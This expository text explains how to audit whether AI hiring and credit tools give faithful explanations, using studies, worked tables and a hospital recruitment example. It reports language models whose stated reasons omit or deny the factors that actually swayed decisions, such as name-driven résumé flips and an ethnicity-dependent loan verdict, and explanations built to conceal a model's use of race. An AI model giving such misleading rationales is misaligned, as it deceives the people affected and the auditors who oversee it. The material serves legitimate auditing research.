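Reviewers might still have some sense of which explanations are faithful. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They showed people a model's explanation of one answer and asked them to infer how the model would answer related questions. If the explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers compared these expectations with the model's actual answers and also collected ratings of how plausible the explanations were.

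The explanations often led people to expect the wrong answers, and the plausible ones were no more reliable than the others. If this holds for hiring tools, a recruiter can learn almost nothing about whether a rationale is faithful from whether it sounds right.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed in *"How Do I Fool You?"* that explanations can mislead people into trusting a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then wrote explanations that closely matched its outputs but cited other, correlated features instead. Participants with legal knowledge were much more willing to trust the model when they saw these explanations than when they saw ones that mentioned race and gender.

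### A review procedure

A reviewer can use an explanation without letting it steer the whole review. The following order keeps the reviewer's own judgement separate from the tool's for as long as possible:

1. Read the file and write down a provisional decision, with reasons, before opening the tool's output.
2. Read the output and the explanation, and compare them with the provisional decision.
3. Check whether each cited fact is in the file, is relevant to the criteria and supports the outcome.
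4. If the reviewer or the applicant disputes a reason, ask for a rerun on an edited case, meaning the same case with the disputed fact changed.
5. Record the final decision, any disagreement with the tool's output or its reasons, and the result of the rerun.

In the nurse's case, the recruiter might read the application and write that she should be put forward because of her strong references, despite her short ward experience. The tool's rejection and its stated reason would then stand out. The recruiter could ask for a rerun with more ward experience, see that the tool still rejects her, and learn that the reason in the letter was wrong.

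Researchers have tested the first step more than the others. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. People also liked these designs less.

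Deciding first, however, can also lead reviewers to reject correct advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the tool afterwards, whether or not it was right. A hospital whose tool is usually more accurate than its staff could make some worse decisions as a result. It can limit this by sending disagreements to a second reviewer instead of automatically keeping the first person's answer.

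None of these experiments tested whether checking every cited fact against the file improves decisions. The maze studies come closest, and they suggest that checking helps most when it is quick and gives a clear answer. The experiments also didn't let reviewers request a rerun, although researchers often use edited cases to test tools directly. The five steps together are therefore a reasonable proposal, but they lack direct experimental support.

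The rerun also raises a legal question in Colorado, where AI may not assist in a review that an applicant has requested. Running the tool again to test its explanation is different from using it for advice, but a regulator might not accept the distinction. A cautious hospital would have the reviewer decide the case before someone else reruns the tool. It should also check the exact wording of the adopted rule.

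The procedure leaves some explanations untested. If the recruiter had also thought ten months too short, she would have agreed with both the verdict and the stated reason, and nobody would have asked for a rerun. The hospital can cover some of these cases by also rerunning a few randomly chosen decisions that the reviewer agreed with.

Time is the main practical obstacle. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 1,430 rejected applications this way would take about 238 hours, or six weeks of one recruiter's work. Reviewing 100 random rejections would take about 17 hours, and the hospital could add any applicants who ask for a review. Emergency triage allows less time per case, but a nurse could enter her own urgency level before seeing the tool's.

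The written record also helps an employer rebut Colorado's presumption, because it documents what the recruiter considered and when she disagreed with the tool. It can reveal patterns that no single review would show. If recruiters wanted to put forward 20 of 100 sampled applicants the tool had rejected, and 15 of those 20 had employment gaps, the hospital would have a good idea of which fact to edit first.

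## Deciding what an explanation claims before testing it

Suppose the recruiter gets her rerun, with five years of ward work added to the nurse's application, and the tool still rejects it. She would probably conclude that the rationale was false. The provider could reply that it meant only that the nurse lacks ward experience, not that more experience would change the result. More reruns wouldn't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the rationale means.

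### Three readings of one sentence

"Rejected for lack of ward experience" could mean any of these:

- With more ward experience, the tool would have put the nurse forward.
- The lack of ward experience was enough for a rejection, even if nothing else had counted against her.
- The lack of ward experience counted for more than any other fact.

An explanation can be true on one reading and false on another. If a tool rejects anyone with either of two faults and an applicant has both, each fault was enough for a rejection, but correcting only one would not have changed the decision.

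The nurse would naturally take the first reading, since she wants to know what to do before she applies again. A recruiter who wants to know whether the tool rejects everyone with ten months' experience needs the second. The third is closest to what US lenders must report when they name principal reasons. Readers might also use an explanation to learn how the tool treats similar people, which calls for a test of prediction gain.

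Shanklin and colleagues credit Jacovi and Goldberg with a later proposal that an explanation should be faithful to the causal story people take from it. On that view, the hospital should test the letter as advice if applicants read it that way.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The first two readings have standard measures, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for models that classify texts such as film reviews. In their setting, an explanation is a set of highlighted words. Let x be the whole input and s the tool's score for the output it gave, which for the nurse is its score for rejection. Then:

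- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the cited facts)
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the cited facts)

A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means removing the cited facts lowered the model's confidence in its output. A negative score means removing them raised its confidence, which would be odd if they were the reasons for the output. For sufficiency, however, a low score is good, because it means the cited facts alone kept confidence about as high as the whole input did.

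Some tools give a verdict but no score. With such a tool, the hospital could submit the same application 20 times and use the share of rejections as s, so 18 rejections would make s equal to 0.90.

Removing a fact from a job application is also harder than deleting a word from a film review. If the tester deleted the line about ten months on a ward, the nurse would appear to have no ward experience, so the tester has to replace the ten months with an amount that nobody would hold against her, such as five years. To keep only the cited fact, the tester would leave the ten months alone and correct whatever else might count against her. Submitting that line by itself would be a poor test, because the tool does not normally receive applications like that.

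Suppose the gap and the short experience are the only facts that could count against the nurse. Here are three tools that would each reject her in 90 percent of runs and give the same rationale, that she lacks ward experience:

| What the tool rejects | s, original application | s, with five years of ward work | s, with the gap closed | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a gap | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
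| Applicants with either fault | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Only applicants with both faults | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tool that rejects applicants with a gap is the hospital's, and its rationale fails both measures. If the tool rejects applicants with either fault, the rationale passes on sufficiency, because short experience alone nearly always leads to a rejection. It fails on comprehensiveness, since five years on a ward would have gained the nurse almost nothing. (A difference of 0.05 is one run in 20, which could easily be chance.)

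If the tool rejects only applicants with both faults, the results are reversed. More ward experience would have got the nurse through, so the advice in the letter is good. But a recruiter who concluded that the tool rejects everyone with ten months' experience would be wrong.

Whether a score is high or low depends on the model and the task, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored randomly chosen words. On film reviews, the words that LIME picked had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09, against 0.06 and 0.33 for random words. They also tested attention, the weights that a model gives to words as it processes a text. Compared with LIME's words, the words with the most attention were a closer match to the ones people had marked, but their comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.13. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their measures were the best, and they called how to measure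 faithfulness an open question.

### When measures rank explanations differently

The claim that one fact counted for more than the others requires a weight for each fact. Testers can check the weights with a measure called infidelity. They change the input, use the weights to calculate how far the score should move, and square the difference between that and the actual movement. Lower infidelity means the weights predict the movement more accurately.

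Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favour a different explanation. A model has four inputs and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Each explanation gives every input a weight and cites the two with the largest weights:

| Inputs cited | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
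|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that cites the first and second inputs has weights of 12, 3, 2 and 1, which are the amounts the score drops when a tester removes each input on its own. It therefore gets a perfect infidelity score, but it does worst on both other measures. The third and fourth inputs account for much of this. Removing only the third lowers the score by 2 points and removing only the fourth lowers it by 1, because the remaining input compensates. Removing both lowers it by 19, which a test that changes one input at a time would miss.

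### The choices that define a test

Shanklin and colleagues worked through eight published measures and concluded that a test depends on which comparisons the tester makes, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how the tester combines the results.

Comprehensiveness changes all the cited facts at once and measures the drop in the score. A related measure removes the most important fact, then the top two, then the top three, and averages the drops in the score. Sufficiency changes everything except the cited facts.

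The direction of the response matters because a score can rise or fall. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls, while the prediction gap on important features measures the size of any change. Suppose a rationale attributes the nurse's rejection to her references, which are in fact excellent. Replacing them with average ones raises the rejection score from 0.80 to 0.95. The prediction gap is 0.15, which counts in the explanation's favour. Comprehensiveness is −0.15, which is more sensible because the references were helping her.

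Most of the eight measures average their results, which can hide a few very bad results among many good ones. One instead takes the correlation between the changes the weights imply and the changes that occur. If every weight were ten times too large, the correlation could still be perfect, but the infidelity score would be very poor.

Shanklin and colleagues think these eight measures disagree because they test different claims. They think this fits better than the possibilities that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is or that some measures are noisy. All eight check a claim about the tool against the tool's outputs, but the word "faithful" doesn't specify which claim. For example, a list of facts could mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it.

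Their analysis covers feature weights and lists of selected facts, so an auditor must turn a prose rationale into a list before applying it. This takes judgement, because a phrase like "Her clinical background is thin" might refer to ward experience, training or both.

### The reference applicant in a credit notice

Shanklin and colleagues examined whether the purpose of an explanation can settle these choices, using the Wells Fargo procedure for explaining credit refusals. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The procedure uses Shapley averaging, the method behind SHAP, to divide the score difference between the refused applicant and an approved reference applicant among the factors, and names those with the largest shares.

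The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). Each extra point multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

Any approved profile can serve as the reference, and the choice can change the reasons. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the log-odds for each year of credit history that the applicant lacks compared with the reference. It also adds 0.5 for every extra 10 percentage points of utilisation, the share of available credit that someone is using. The applicant has 2 years of history and 60 percent utilisation:

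| Reference applicant | Share due to credit history | Share due to utilisation | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong: 20 years, 10 percent | 3.6 | 2.5 | Credit history |
| Barely approved: 5 years, 40 percent | 0.6 | 1.0 | Utilisation |

Nair and colleagues say it is common to use a reference with the best or nearly the best value on every factor. They consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable, and their own illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile. Another option is the closest point to the applicant at which the model would have approved the loan. This shows the smallest change that would have been enough, but the point differs between applicants, which makes it harder to explain to customers. Its position is also uncertain, because the lender estimates the boundary between approval and denial from data.

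Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with someone who barely qualified. A refusal notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, so this is the natural comparison. The notice is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with an ideal borrower does this badly. They add that one method in the official commentary on Regulation B uses people who barely passed, but this point is weaker because the commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants.

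### Factors that matter only together

An explanation's purpose helps less in deciding what it claims when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

Shapley averaging splits the joint effect. If utilisation switches from the reference's level to the applicant's first, it adds nothing, because the credit history is still good. If it switches after the credit history, it adds 4. The average is 2, and the same reasoning gives credit history 2:

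| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the unnamed factors would help the applicant more than correcting either of these. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are more than 6 above the reference, and this applicant's are 9.5 above it. Correcting her utilisation would bring her to 5.5 and get her approved, while correcting only the late payments would leave her at 6.5, still refused. If the utilisation figure were a reporting error, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

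The Shapley shares have the advantage of adding up to 9.5, the full difference between the two applicants, while the falls in the right-hand column add up to 13.5 because they include the joint effect twice. But a notice doesn't state any shares, so it is unclear why they should determine which factors it names.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't always better. Suppose instead that the model adds 4 if either the history or the utilisation is bad, and that both are bad. Correcting only one would change nothing, so this ranking would give both factors zero, although together they account for the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule, but conclude that a lender using Shapley shares has to explain why dividing up joint effects serves the applicant.

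FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview from a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, considers a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the mortgage is large. If a lender named this combination in its explanation, an applicant might rush to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

Grouping related data into factors also makes an explanation less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for revolving credit doesn't show whether the trouble was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. Even when the shares add up exactly, the lender may not know which of these to name.

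### The 2023 tests of lenders' tools

Before this framework existed, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested explanation tools from five companies and four open-source versions. Each tool had to identify the four main drivers of a model's decision to reject each of 3,000 credit card applicants.

In one test, the researchers looked for another applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four named features, and checked whether the model rejected that person too. This resembles sufficiency, but uses real people instead of edited cases. In the other test, they improved the four features and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell, which resembles comprehensiveness. Because they did not know the true drivers, they compared the results with those for randomly chosen features and for features closely correlated with the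 named ones.

Some tools clearly beat these benchmarks, while others did no better than random features. The best tools all ranked features by their largest positive SHAP values, which mark the features that raised the predicted risk most. Tools that ignored the sign, or used LIME, performed poorly on complex models. Ignoring the sign can lead a tool to list a feature that lowered the predicted risk as a reason for a high one.

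Even the good tools did better on one test than on the other. Most applicants who matched a rejected applicant on the four features were also rejected, but improving those features reduced the predicted risk only modestly. Blattner and colleagues attribute this to correlation between features. Someone who matches an applicant on four features probably resembles her on many related ones, whereas editing the four leaves the related ones unchanged. In a model with hundreds of features, four seldom have much effect by themselves. A lender could therefore have called the same list of reasons good or mediocre, depending on which test it reported.

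### Whether any pass mark is arbitrary

A provider can try several measures and publish the one its explanations pass, so a sceptic could conclude that testing is pointless. Shanklin and colleagues quote researchers who judged some measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) gives the sceptic more support. It applied two measures of faithfulness to four language models' explanations of their own answers, and the measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. One measure averages three checks, including whether the model recognises that it lacks information after the researchers delete words it had called important. The other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and counts the original as faithful if the model then switches its answer.

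Part of that conflict may come from the pass marks. Dhaini and colleagues labelled only the top quarter of explanations as faithful on the first measure. If the second measure passed three-quarters of them, at least half the labels would conflict even if both measures ranked the explanations identically. The second measure also has a weakness, because a model that goes along with whatever it reads would pass. Dhaini and colleagues advise against treating any single measure as the truth.

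Shanklin and colleagues answer this kind of worry by arguing that an explanation's form, governing rules and purpose can justify one test over another. Their credit case only partly supports this. It gives good reasons for choosing a reference near the boundary, but it doesn't settle how to treat joint effects, and it leaves for later what response should count and how to combine results. Still, a provider that must justify its test by the explanation's purpose can no longer pick whichever test it passes. For example, a hospital that sends letters to applicants would struggle to justify testing only sufficiency, because applicants want to know what would change the result.

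A measure that doesn't distinguish a serious explanation from a random one should be dropped, whatever the purpose. *DocXEval* (2026), which compared explanation methods for models that read documents, found two faithfulness measures that did not correlate with the others. They also failed to separate good methods from bad ones reliably, so they are more likely to be noisy than to be testing a different claim. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes screening for noise by estimating how often a measure gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score.

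The pass mark is partly a convention. When a letter claims that more experience would have reversed the decision, there is a natural pass mark, because the tool's verdict either changes or doesn't. But someone has to choose how many letters out of 100 may fail, just as US agencies chose a threshold for the four-fifths rule. A stricter limit makes sense if applicants might spend a year acting on false advice.

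### A form for the auditor

An auditor can write these choices down in a few lines. It is best to do so before running the test, so that the results can't influence the choices. The form below covers the nurse's letter and a credit notice with two reasons:

| Item | The hospital's letter | The credit notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With enough ward experience, the tool would have put her forward | Correcting a named factor would help the applicant more than correcting an unnamed one |
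| Comparison | Her application with five years of ward work instead of ten months, run 20 times | The application with each factor in turn set to the level of someone who barely qualified |
| Response | The tool puts her forward in most runs | The predicted risk falls more for each named factor than for any unnamed one |
| Combination | The share of sampled letters that pass | The notice fails if any unnamed factor beats a named one. The auditor also changes factors in pairs, to catch penalties that either one can trigger |
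| Justification | Applicants use the letter to decide what to change before they reapply | Applicants use the notice to find errors and to improve their chances |

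## Testing for factors an explanation leaves out

The hospital's form tests only what a letter claims about the fact it cites, so a letter can pass and still leave out something that mattered. If the tool rejected only applicants with both short ward experience and an employment gap, the nurse's letter would pass, but she wouldn't learn from it that the gap had also counted against her. To find such omissions, a tester has to change facts that the explanation doesn't mention and see whether the output changes.

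### A check that needs no reruns

Before running the tool again, the tester can read a sample of outputs and look for rationales that contradict the decisions. If an applicant is rejected with a rationale that they meet every requirement, the tester can spot the error without access to the tool. Roy and colleagues found that language models screening résumés sometimes return decisions that don't fit the reasons they give. A hospital that finds many contradictions can go back to the provider before paying for further tests.

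Finding none proves little. Roy and colleagues themselves separate this visible consistency from faithfulness, and the nurse's false rationale fits her rejection perfectly well.

### The procedure

The full test takes six steps:

1. Choose a factor that might affect the output and that explanations seldom mention.
2. Collect real cases that have this factor, together with the explanations the tool originally gave.
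3. Edit each case so that only this factor changes, and submit it.
4. Submit an unchanged copy of each case as well, to measure how often the output changes by chance.
5. Count the reversals in both sets. An edited case whose output reversed is an informative case, because it suggests that the factor mattered.
6. Read the original explanation for each informative case. The omission rate is the share of them that did not mention the factor.

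Suppose the hospital's recruiters have noticed that many of the rejections they disagree with involve employment gaps. The hospital finds 400 applications with a gap among the 1,430 that the tool rejected, and tests them all:

| What the hospital does | Result |
|---|---|
| Resubmits the 400 applications unchanged | 8 advance (2%) |
| Resubmits the 400 applications with the gap closed | 60 advance (15%) |
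| Reads the original rationales for those 60 | 6 mention the gap and 54 do not |
| Calculates the omission rate | 54 / 60 = 90% |

With 60 informative cases, the 95 percent interval for this rate is about 80 to 95 percent. Even at the low end, four out of five of these applicants got a letter that left out a fact that would have changed the result. A rule with a pass mark would also have to set a minimum number of informative cases. The test takes 800 runs of the tool, and a recruiter could read 60 three-sentence rationales in about an hour.

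The other 340 applications don't count towards the omission rate, because they were still rejected after the gap was closed and it may have been correct to leave the gap out of their rationales. Some of these applicants would have been rejected whatever their employment history. Others may have had two faults that were each enough for a rejection. The hospital can look for these cases by closing the gap and correcting a second fault in the same application.

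### Reversals that happen by chance

Eight applications advanced without any edit. They were presumably close calls that the tool might have advanced the first time by chance. About eight of the 60 edited applications probably advanced for the same reason, and in those cases the gap had no effect to include in the rationale.

The hospital can't tell which eight they were. If all eight were among the 54 omissions, the rate would be 46 out of 52, or 88 percent. If they included all six applications whose rationales mentioned the gap, the remaining 52 would all be omissions. The true rate is therefore about 88 to 100 percent, and chance makes little difference to the conclusion.

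Comparing the results with unchanged copies would make a big difference with a less stable tool. Suppose 50 of the 400 unchanged copies had advanced. Only about ten of the 60 reversals would then be due to the edit, and the omission rate could be as low as 4 out of 10. A hospital that skipped the unchanged copies would have reported 90 percent whether or not the tool was stable.

A tester can reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) notes that this doesn't guarantee identical answers. It also means the tester is using different settings from the hospital's, unless the hospital sets the temperature to zero too.

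Researchers who compare two versions of an application often account for chance in another way, by counting how often the decision changes in each direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, advancing only the White-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443.

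If the names had no effect, those 1,396 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b reversals one way and c the other, the test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Here it is 509² / 1,396, or about 186, far above 3.84, so the names had an effect.

The hospital can't use this method on its 400 applications because they all started as rejections and could only reverse in one direction. It needs the unchanged copies instead. Neither method shows which individual reversals were due to chance. Before telling an applicant that her letter was wrong, the hospital should run both versions of her application several times.

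### Résumés that differ only in the name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found even higher omission rates than in this example. They took about 110 real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White and male or female applicant. They then asked language models whether to interview each applicant and told them not to discriminate.

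With a bare prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or a warning that only the top 10 percent of applicants should get an interview. With these details, the models favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points.

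Three of the models had to give a short justification with each answer. Where the difference between groups was significant, Karvonen and Marks searched these justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender.

A closer test used Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write out longer reasoning before it answers. In one setting, it recommended interviews for Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision flipped on 63 résumés when the name changed. Its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of those 63 cases, an omission rate of 100 percent, with a 95 percent interval that starts at about 94. Some of the decisions may have flipped by chance, but excluding them would leave the rate at 100 percent.

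A model assessed the same résumé under two names, with about 20 years of computing work, mostly for the government and military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model judged the core skills transferable and recommended an interview. The stated grounds for rejecting Todd Baker were the government and military background and the lack of experience at modern technology companies. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would find it sensible, but comparing the two shows that something other than the stated reasons made the difference.

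The hospital should therefore test the tool with its full instructions, including any details about the hospital and the post. A test with a simplified prompt could find no reversals and miss an effect on real applicants.

### Searching for factors nobody thought of

An omission rate applies to one factor. The hospital's 90 percent is about employment gaps, and it would be the same whether or not the tool also reacted to postcodes, hobbies or spelling mistakes. (A test of prediction gain depends less on having the right list of factors.)

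Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that explanations leave out. They grouped similar applications, picked 30 as examples and had a language model suggest facts in them that might sway a decision. For each suggestion, a second model wrote two versions of every application, one that emphasised the fact and one that removed or reversed it. The model under test decided on both versions and explained each decision. Where the two decisions differed, another model checked whether the explanations cited the fact as a reason.

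The search reported a factor if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the explanations cited it in no more than 30 percent of the reversals. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The search reported 52 results, many of which overlap because it tested gender and race in several ways and on several models. The average shift was 3.4 percentage points. Every reported gender effect favoured women, and every reported effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants.

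It also found factors that an ordinary bias audit would not test for. One model favored Spanish-speaking applicants for a computing job that didn't require Spanish. Some models approved more loans when the application used formal language or had no grammatical errors.

In one loan application, a janitor with a poor credit score stated an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it, citing an exceptionally high income for a janitor and possible fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved it, citing the same figure as a strong income. Across 1,490 applications, stating a minority ethnicity raised the approval rate by 6 percentage points, but the explanations hardly ever cited ethnicity.

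Arcuschin and colleagues collected one answer per version and used McNemar's test to account for chance, so some of the reversals they checked for mentions of the factor were probably random. This hardly affects the conclusion, because ethnicity was cited in only 1.7 percent of cases.

Many of the explanations were faithful, at least on this test, and most of the factors that shifted decisions appeared in the models' reasons. Moving an applicant's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 points in one test, and the explanations cited location every time. Models can mention a factor in one task and omit it in another. Good English raised one model's interview rate by 21.5 points, and most of the explanations cited it, but the models rarely mentioned it when explaining loan decisions. A provider's low omission rate for loans is therefore weak evidence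 about a hiring tool.

#### Checking that the search works

A search may find no omitted factors because it is bad at detecting them. Arcuschin and colleagues tested theirs by planting factors. In 40 cases, they instructed a model to favour or penalise applicants for a particular fact without mentioning it, and the search caught 34. In another 40, they told the model to state the factor openly, and the search correctly flagged none of them.

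The hospital could do the same with a test copy of its tool. It could instruct the copy to reject anyone who lists a particular hobby and to leave that reason out of its explanations, then see whether the person running the test finds out.

The search still depends on what the first model suggests, and its results vary. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran it five times on the same loan applications with one model, it reported gender every time but ethnicity only twice. Combining several sources of ideas is better. Recruiters can name the facts they suspect, and the hospital's records can show which facts are more common among rejected applicants than among those the tool put forward. These sources suggest which facts to edit first, though neither proves that the tool used those facts.

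Cost isn't a serious obstacle. Arcuschin and colleagues spent about $5,000 testing seven models on three tasks. They estimate that testing one model for 100 factors on 1,000 applications would cost roughly $90 to $550, depending mostly on the model's price.

### Edits that change two things

Changing a name is easy. Most other edits risk changing something else as well, and then nobody can tell which change reversed the decision.

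Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check whether their edits also changed things other than the factor being tested, and they dropped 42 percent of the suggested factors for this reason. For job applications, they dropped 65 percent. In one test of school prestige, the edit replaced a community college with Harvard but also turned a two-year degree into a four-year one. Edits that made a résumé longer added achievements, and edits that made an applicant look older added years of experience.

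Employment gaps are just as hard to test in isolation. Suppose the nurse left a clinic job in June 2021 and started her next job in June 2023. The tester could close the gap by extending the clinic job by two years, but that would also give her two more years of experience. The tester could instead move everything before the gap two years later, including the date she qualified. That would keep her experience the same but make her look two years younger.

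Both edits change something besides the gap, but their side effects differ. If each edit gets her through, the gap is the most likely reason, since closing it is the main change they share. The tester can also test a side effect separately by moving the start of the clinic job two years earlier and leaving the gap open, which adds as much experience as the first edit. If the tool still rejects her, the extra experience was not what got her through.

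Some facts can't be separated this way. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured people linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college also signals other things, such as prestige, so this preference alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race. Karvonen and Marks could get better evidence than most testers because they could alter the models' internal workings. When they neutralised the internal signals associated with race, the preference mostly disappeared. A hospital that uses a model through a provider can't do this, so it should report that the tool reacts to the college without claiming to know why.

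Testers can also make mistakes when assigning edits to applications. In a side test of different instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran found that a fault in their own schedule had given Black names to weaker applications on average. This produced an apparent penalty of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which disappeared when they compared names on the same applications. The hospital avoids this problem by comparing each edited application only with its own original.

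#### Unrealistic cases

An edit can also make an application unrealistic. The software that Arcuschin and colleagues used gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation and described a student with mediocre grades as second-best in the class. A tool might respond to the oddity rather than to the fact being tested.

Traces of the original factor left elsewhere in the record cause similar problems. If the nurse's covering letter mentions her two years away from work, removing the gap from her employment history creates a contradiction. In the emergency department, deleting a patient's twelve earlier visits achieves little if the notes still describe him as well known to staff.

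Someone who knows the field should therefore read the edited cases. The tester can mix 20 edited applications with 20 untouched ones and ask a recruiter to pick out the edited ones. If she does much better than guessing, the edits need more work.

### What counts as a mention

A provider has most room to argue over the last step of the procedure, reading the explanations, even though it looks simple. Suppose nine of the hospital's 54 explanations counted as omissions contain a phrase such as "a less settled career than other candidates". If that counts as mentioning the gap, the omission rate falls from 90 percent (54 of 60) to 75 percent (45 of 60).

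The best rule depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant should be able to tell from the phrase which fact in her application counted against her. "A two-year break in employment" meets that standard, but "a less settled career" probably doesn't, since it could equally mean frequent changes of job. Under US credit law, a lender is similarly expected to write "insufficient bank references" instead of something broader. The hospital should set the rule before anyone reads the rationales, and it can also report the rate under a more generous rule.

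Arcuschin and colleagues counted a fact as mentioned only if the explanation used it as a reason, so repeating it in a summary of the application was not enough. This is sensible, because a rationale that lists the nurse's whole work history doesn't show her how the gap affected the decision. But they also counted a fact as mentioned when the explanation dismissed it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, sometimes noted a loan applicant's demographics and added that they had no bearing on the decision. If the fact did change the decision, such a statement misleads the applicant more than omitting the fact would. The hospital should count these denials separately from mentions.

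Three other choices affect the number:

- **Which explanation to read.** Arcuschin and colleagues counted a mention in the explanation for either version. The hospital should read only the original, since that is what it sent. It doesn't help the nurse if the rationale for her edited application praises her continuous employment.
- **Whether to use a cut-off.** A factor that explanations cite in 35 percent of reversals drops off Arcuschin and colleagues' list, although 65 percent of the explanations leave it out. A cut-off is useful for a search, but a hospital should report the rate itself.
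- **Who does the reading.** Two of the researchers labelled 100 explanations separately. Their agreement scored 0.74 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Eight language models matched the human labels on 84 to 90 of the 100.

One of the language models' most common mistakes was treating any reference to an applicant's education as a reason for the decision. Mistakes like this make a tool look more faithful than it is, and they caused all six misses in the test with planted factors. Two recruiters can read 60 rationales in full and discuss the ones they disagree about. If there are thousands, they can check a sample of the labels that a model assigns.

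### Testing one decision at a time

The omission rate describes a tool as a whole, but someone who contests a rejection wants to know about her own case. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method for testing individual decisions. The auditor takes one application, changes protected characteristics such as sex, race and age to those of the advantaged group, leaves the qualifications unchanged and scores it again. If the new score falls on the other side of the pass mark, the method flags the decision. The test takes only two queries per application.

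Barach tested the method on simple statistical models trained on public data, not on a real hiring tool or a language model. One model predicted high incomes from US census records, as a stand-in for deciding whom to advance. Changing the protected characteristics reversed 8 percent of its decisions, and 0.9 percent of all decisions changed from rejection to acceptance.

Those rejections are rare, so it helps to know where to look. Barach ranked the decisions by how far the score moved, and the top 5 percent contained 55 percent of the people who would otherwise have advanced. Reviewing the same number of people chosen for belonging to a disadvantaged group would have found 6 percent of those people.

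An earlier version of the method instead measured what share of the total feature weights came from protected characteristics. It was worse than chance at identifying the reversed decisions. A characteristic can have a large share of the weight for someone so far below the pass mark that they would fail anyway, and a small share for someone whose result it changes. This is a good reason to base an omission test on reversals rather than weights.

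The method also produces its own explanation. As with many such explanations, the weights come from a simpler model that approximates the one under audit. In Barach's worked example, an applicant's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3, about 38 points, when the protected characteristics change. The reversal is solid evidence, but the explanation attributes only 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of 21.5, which is little more than half of the rise.

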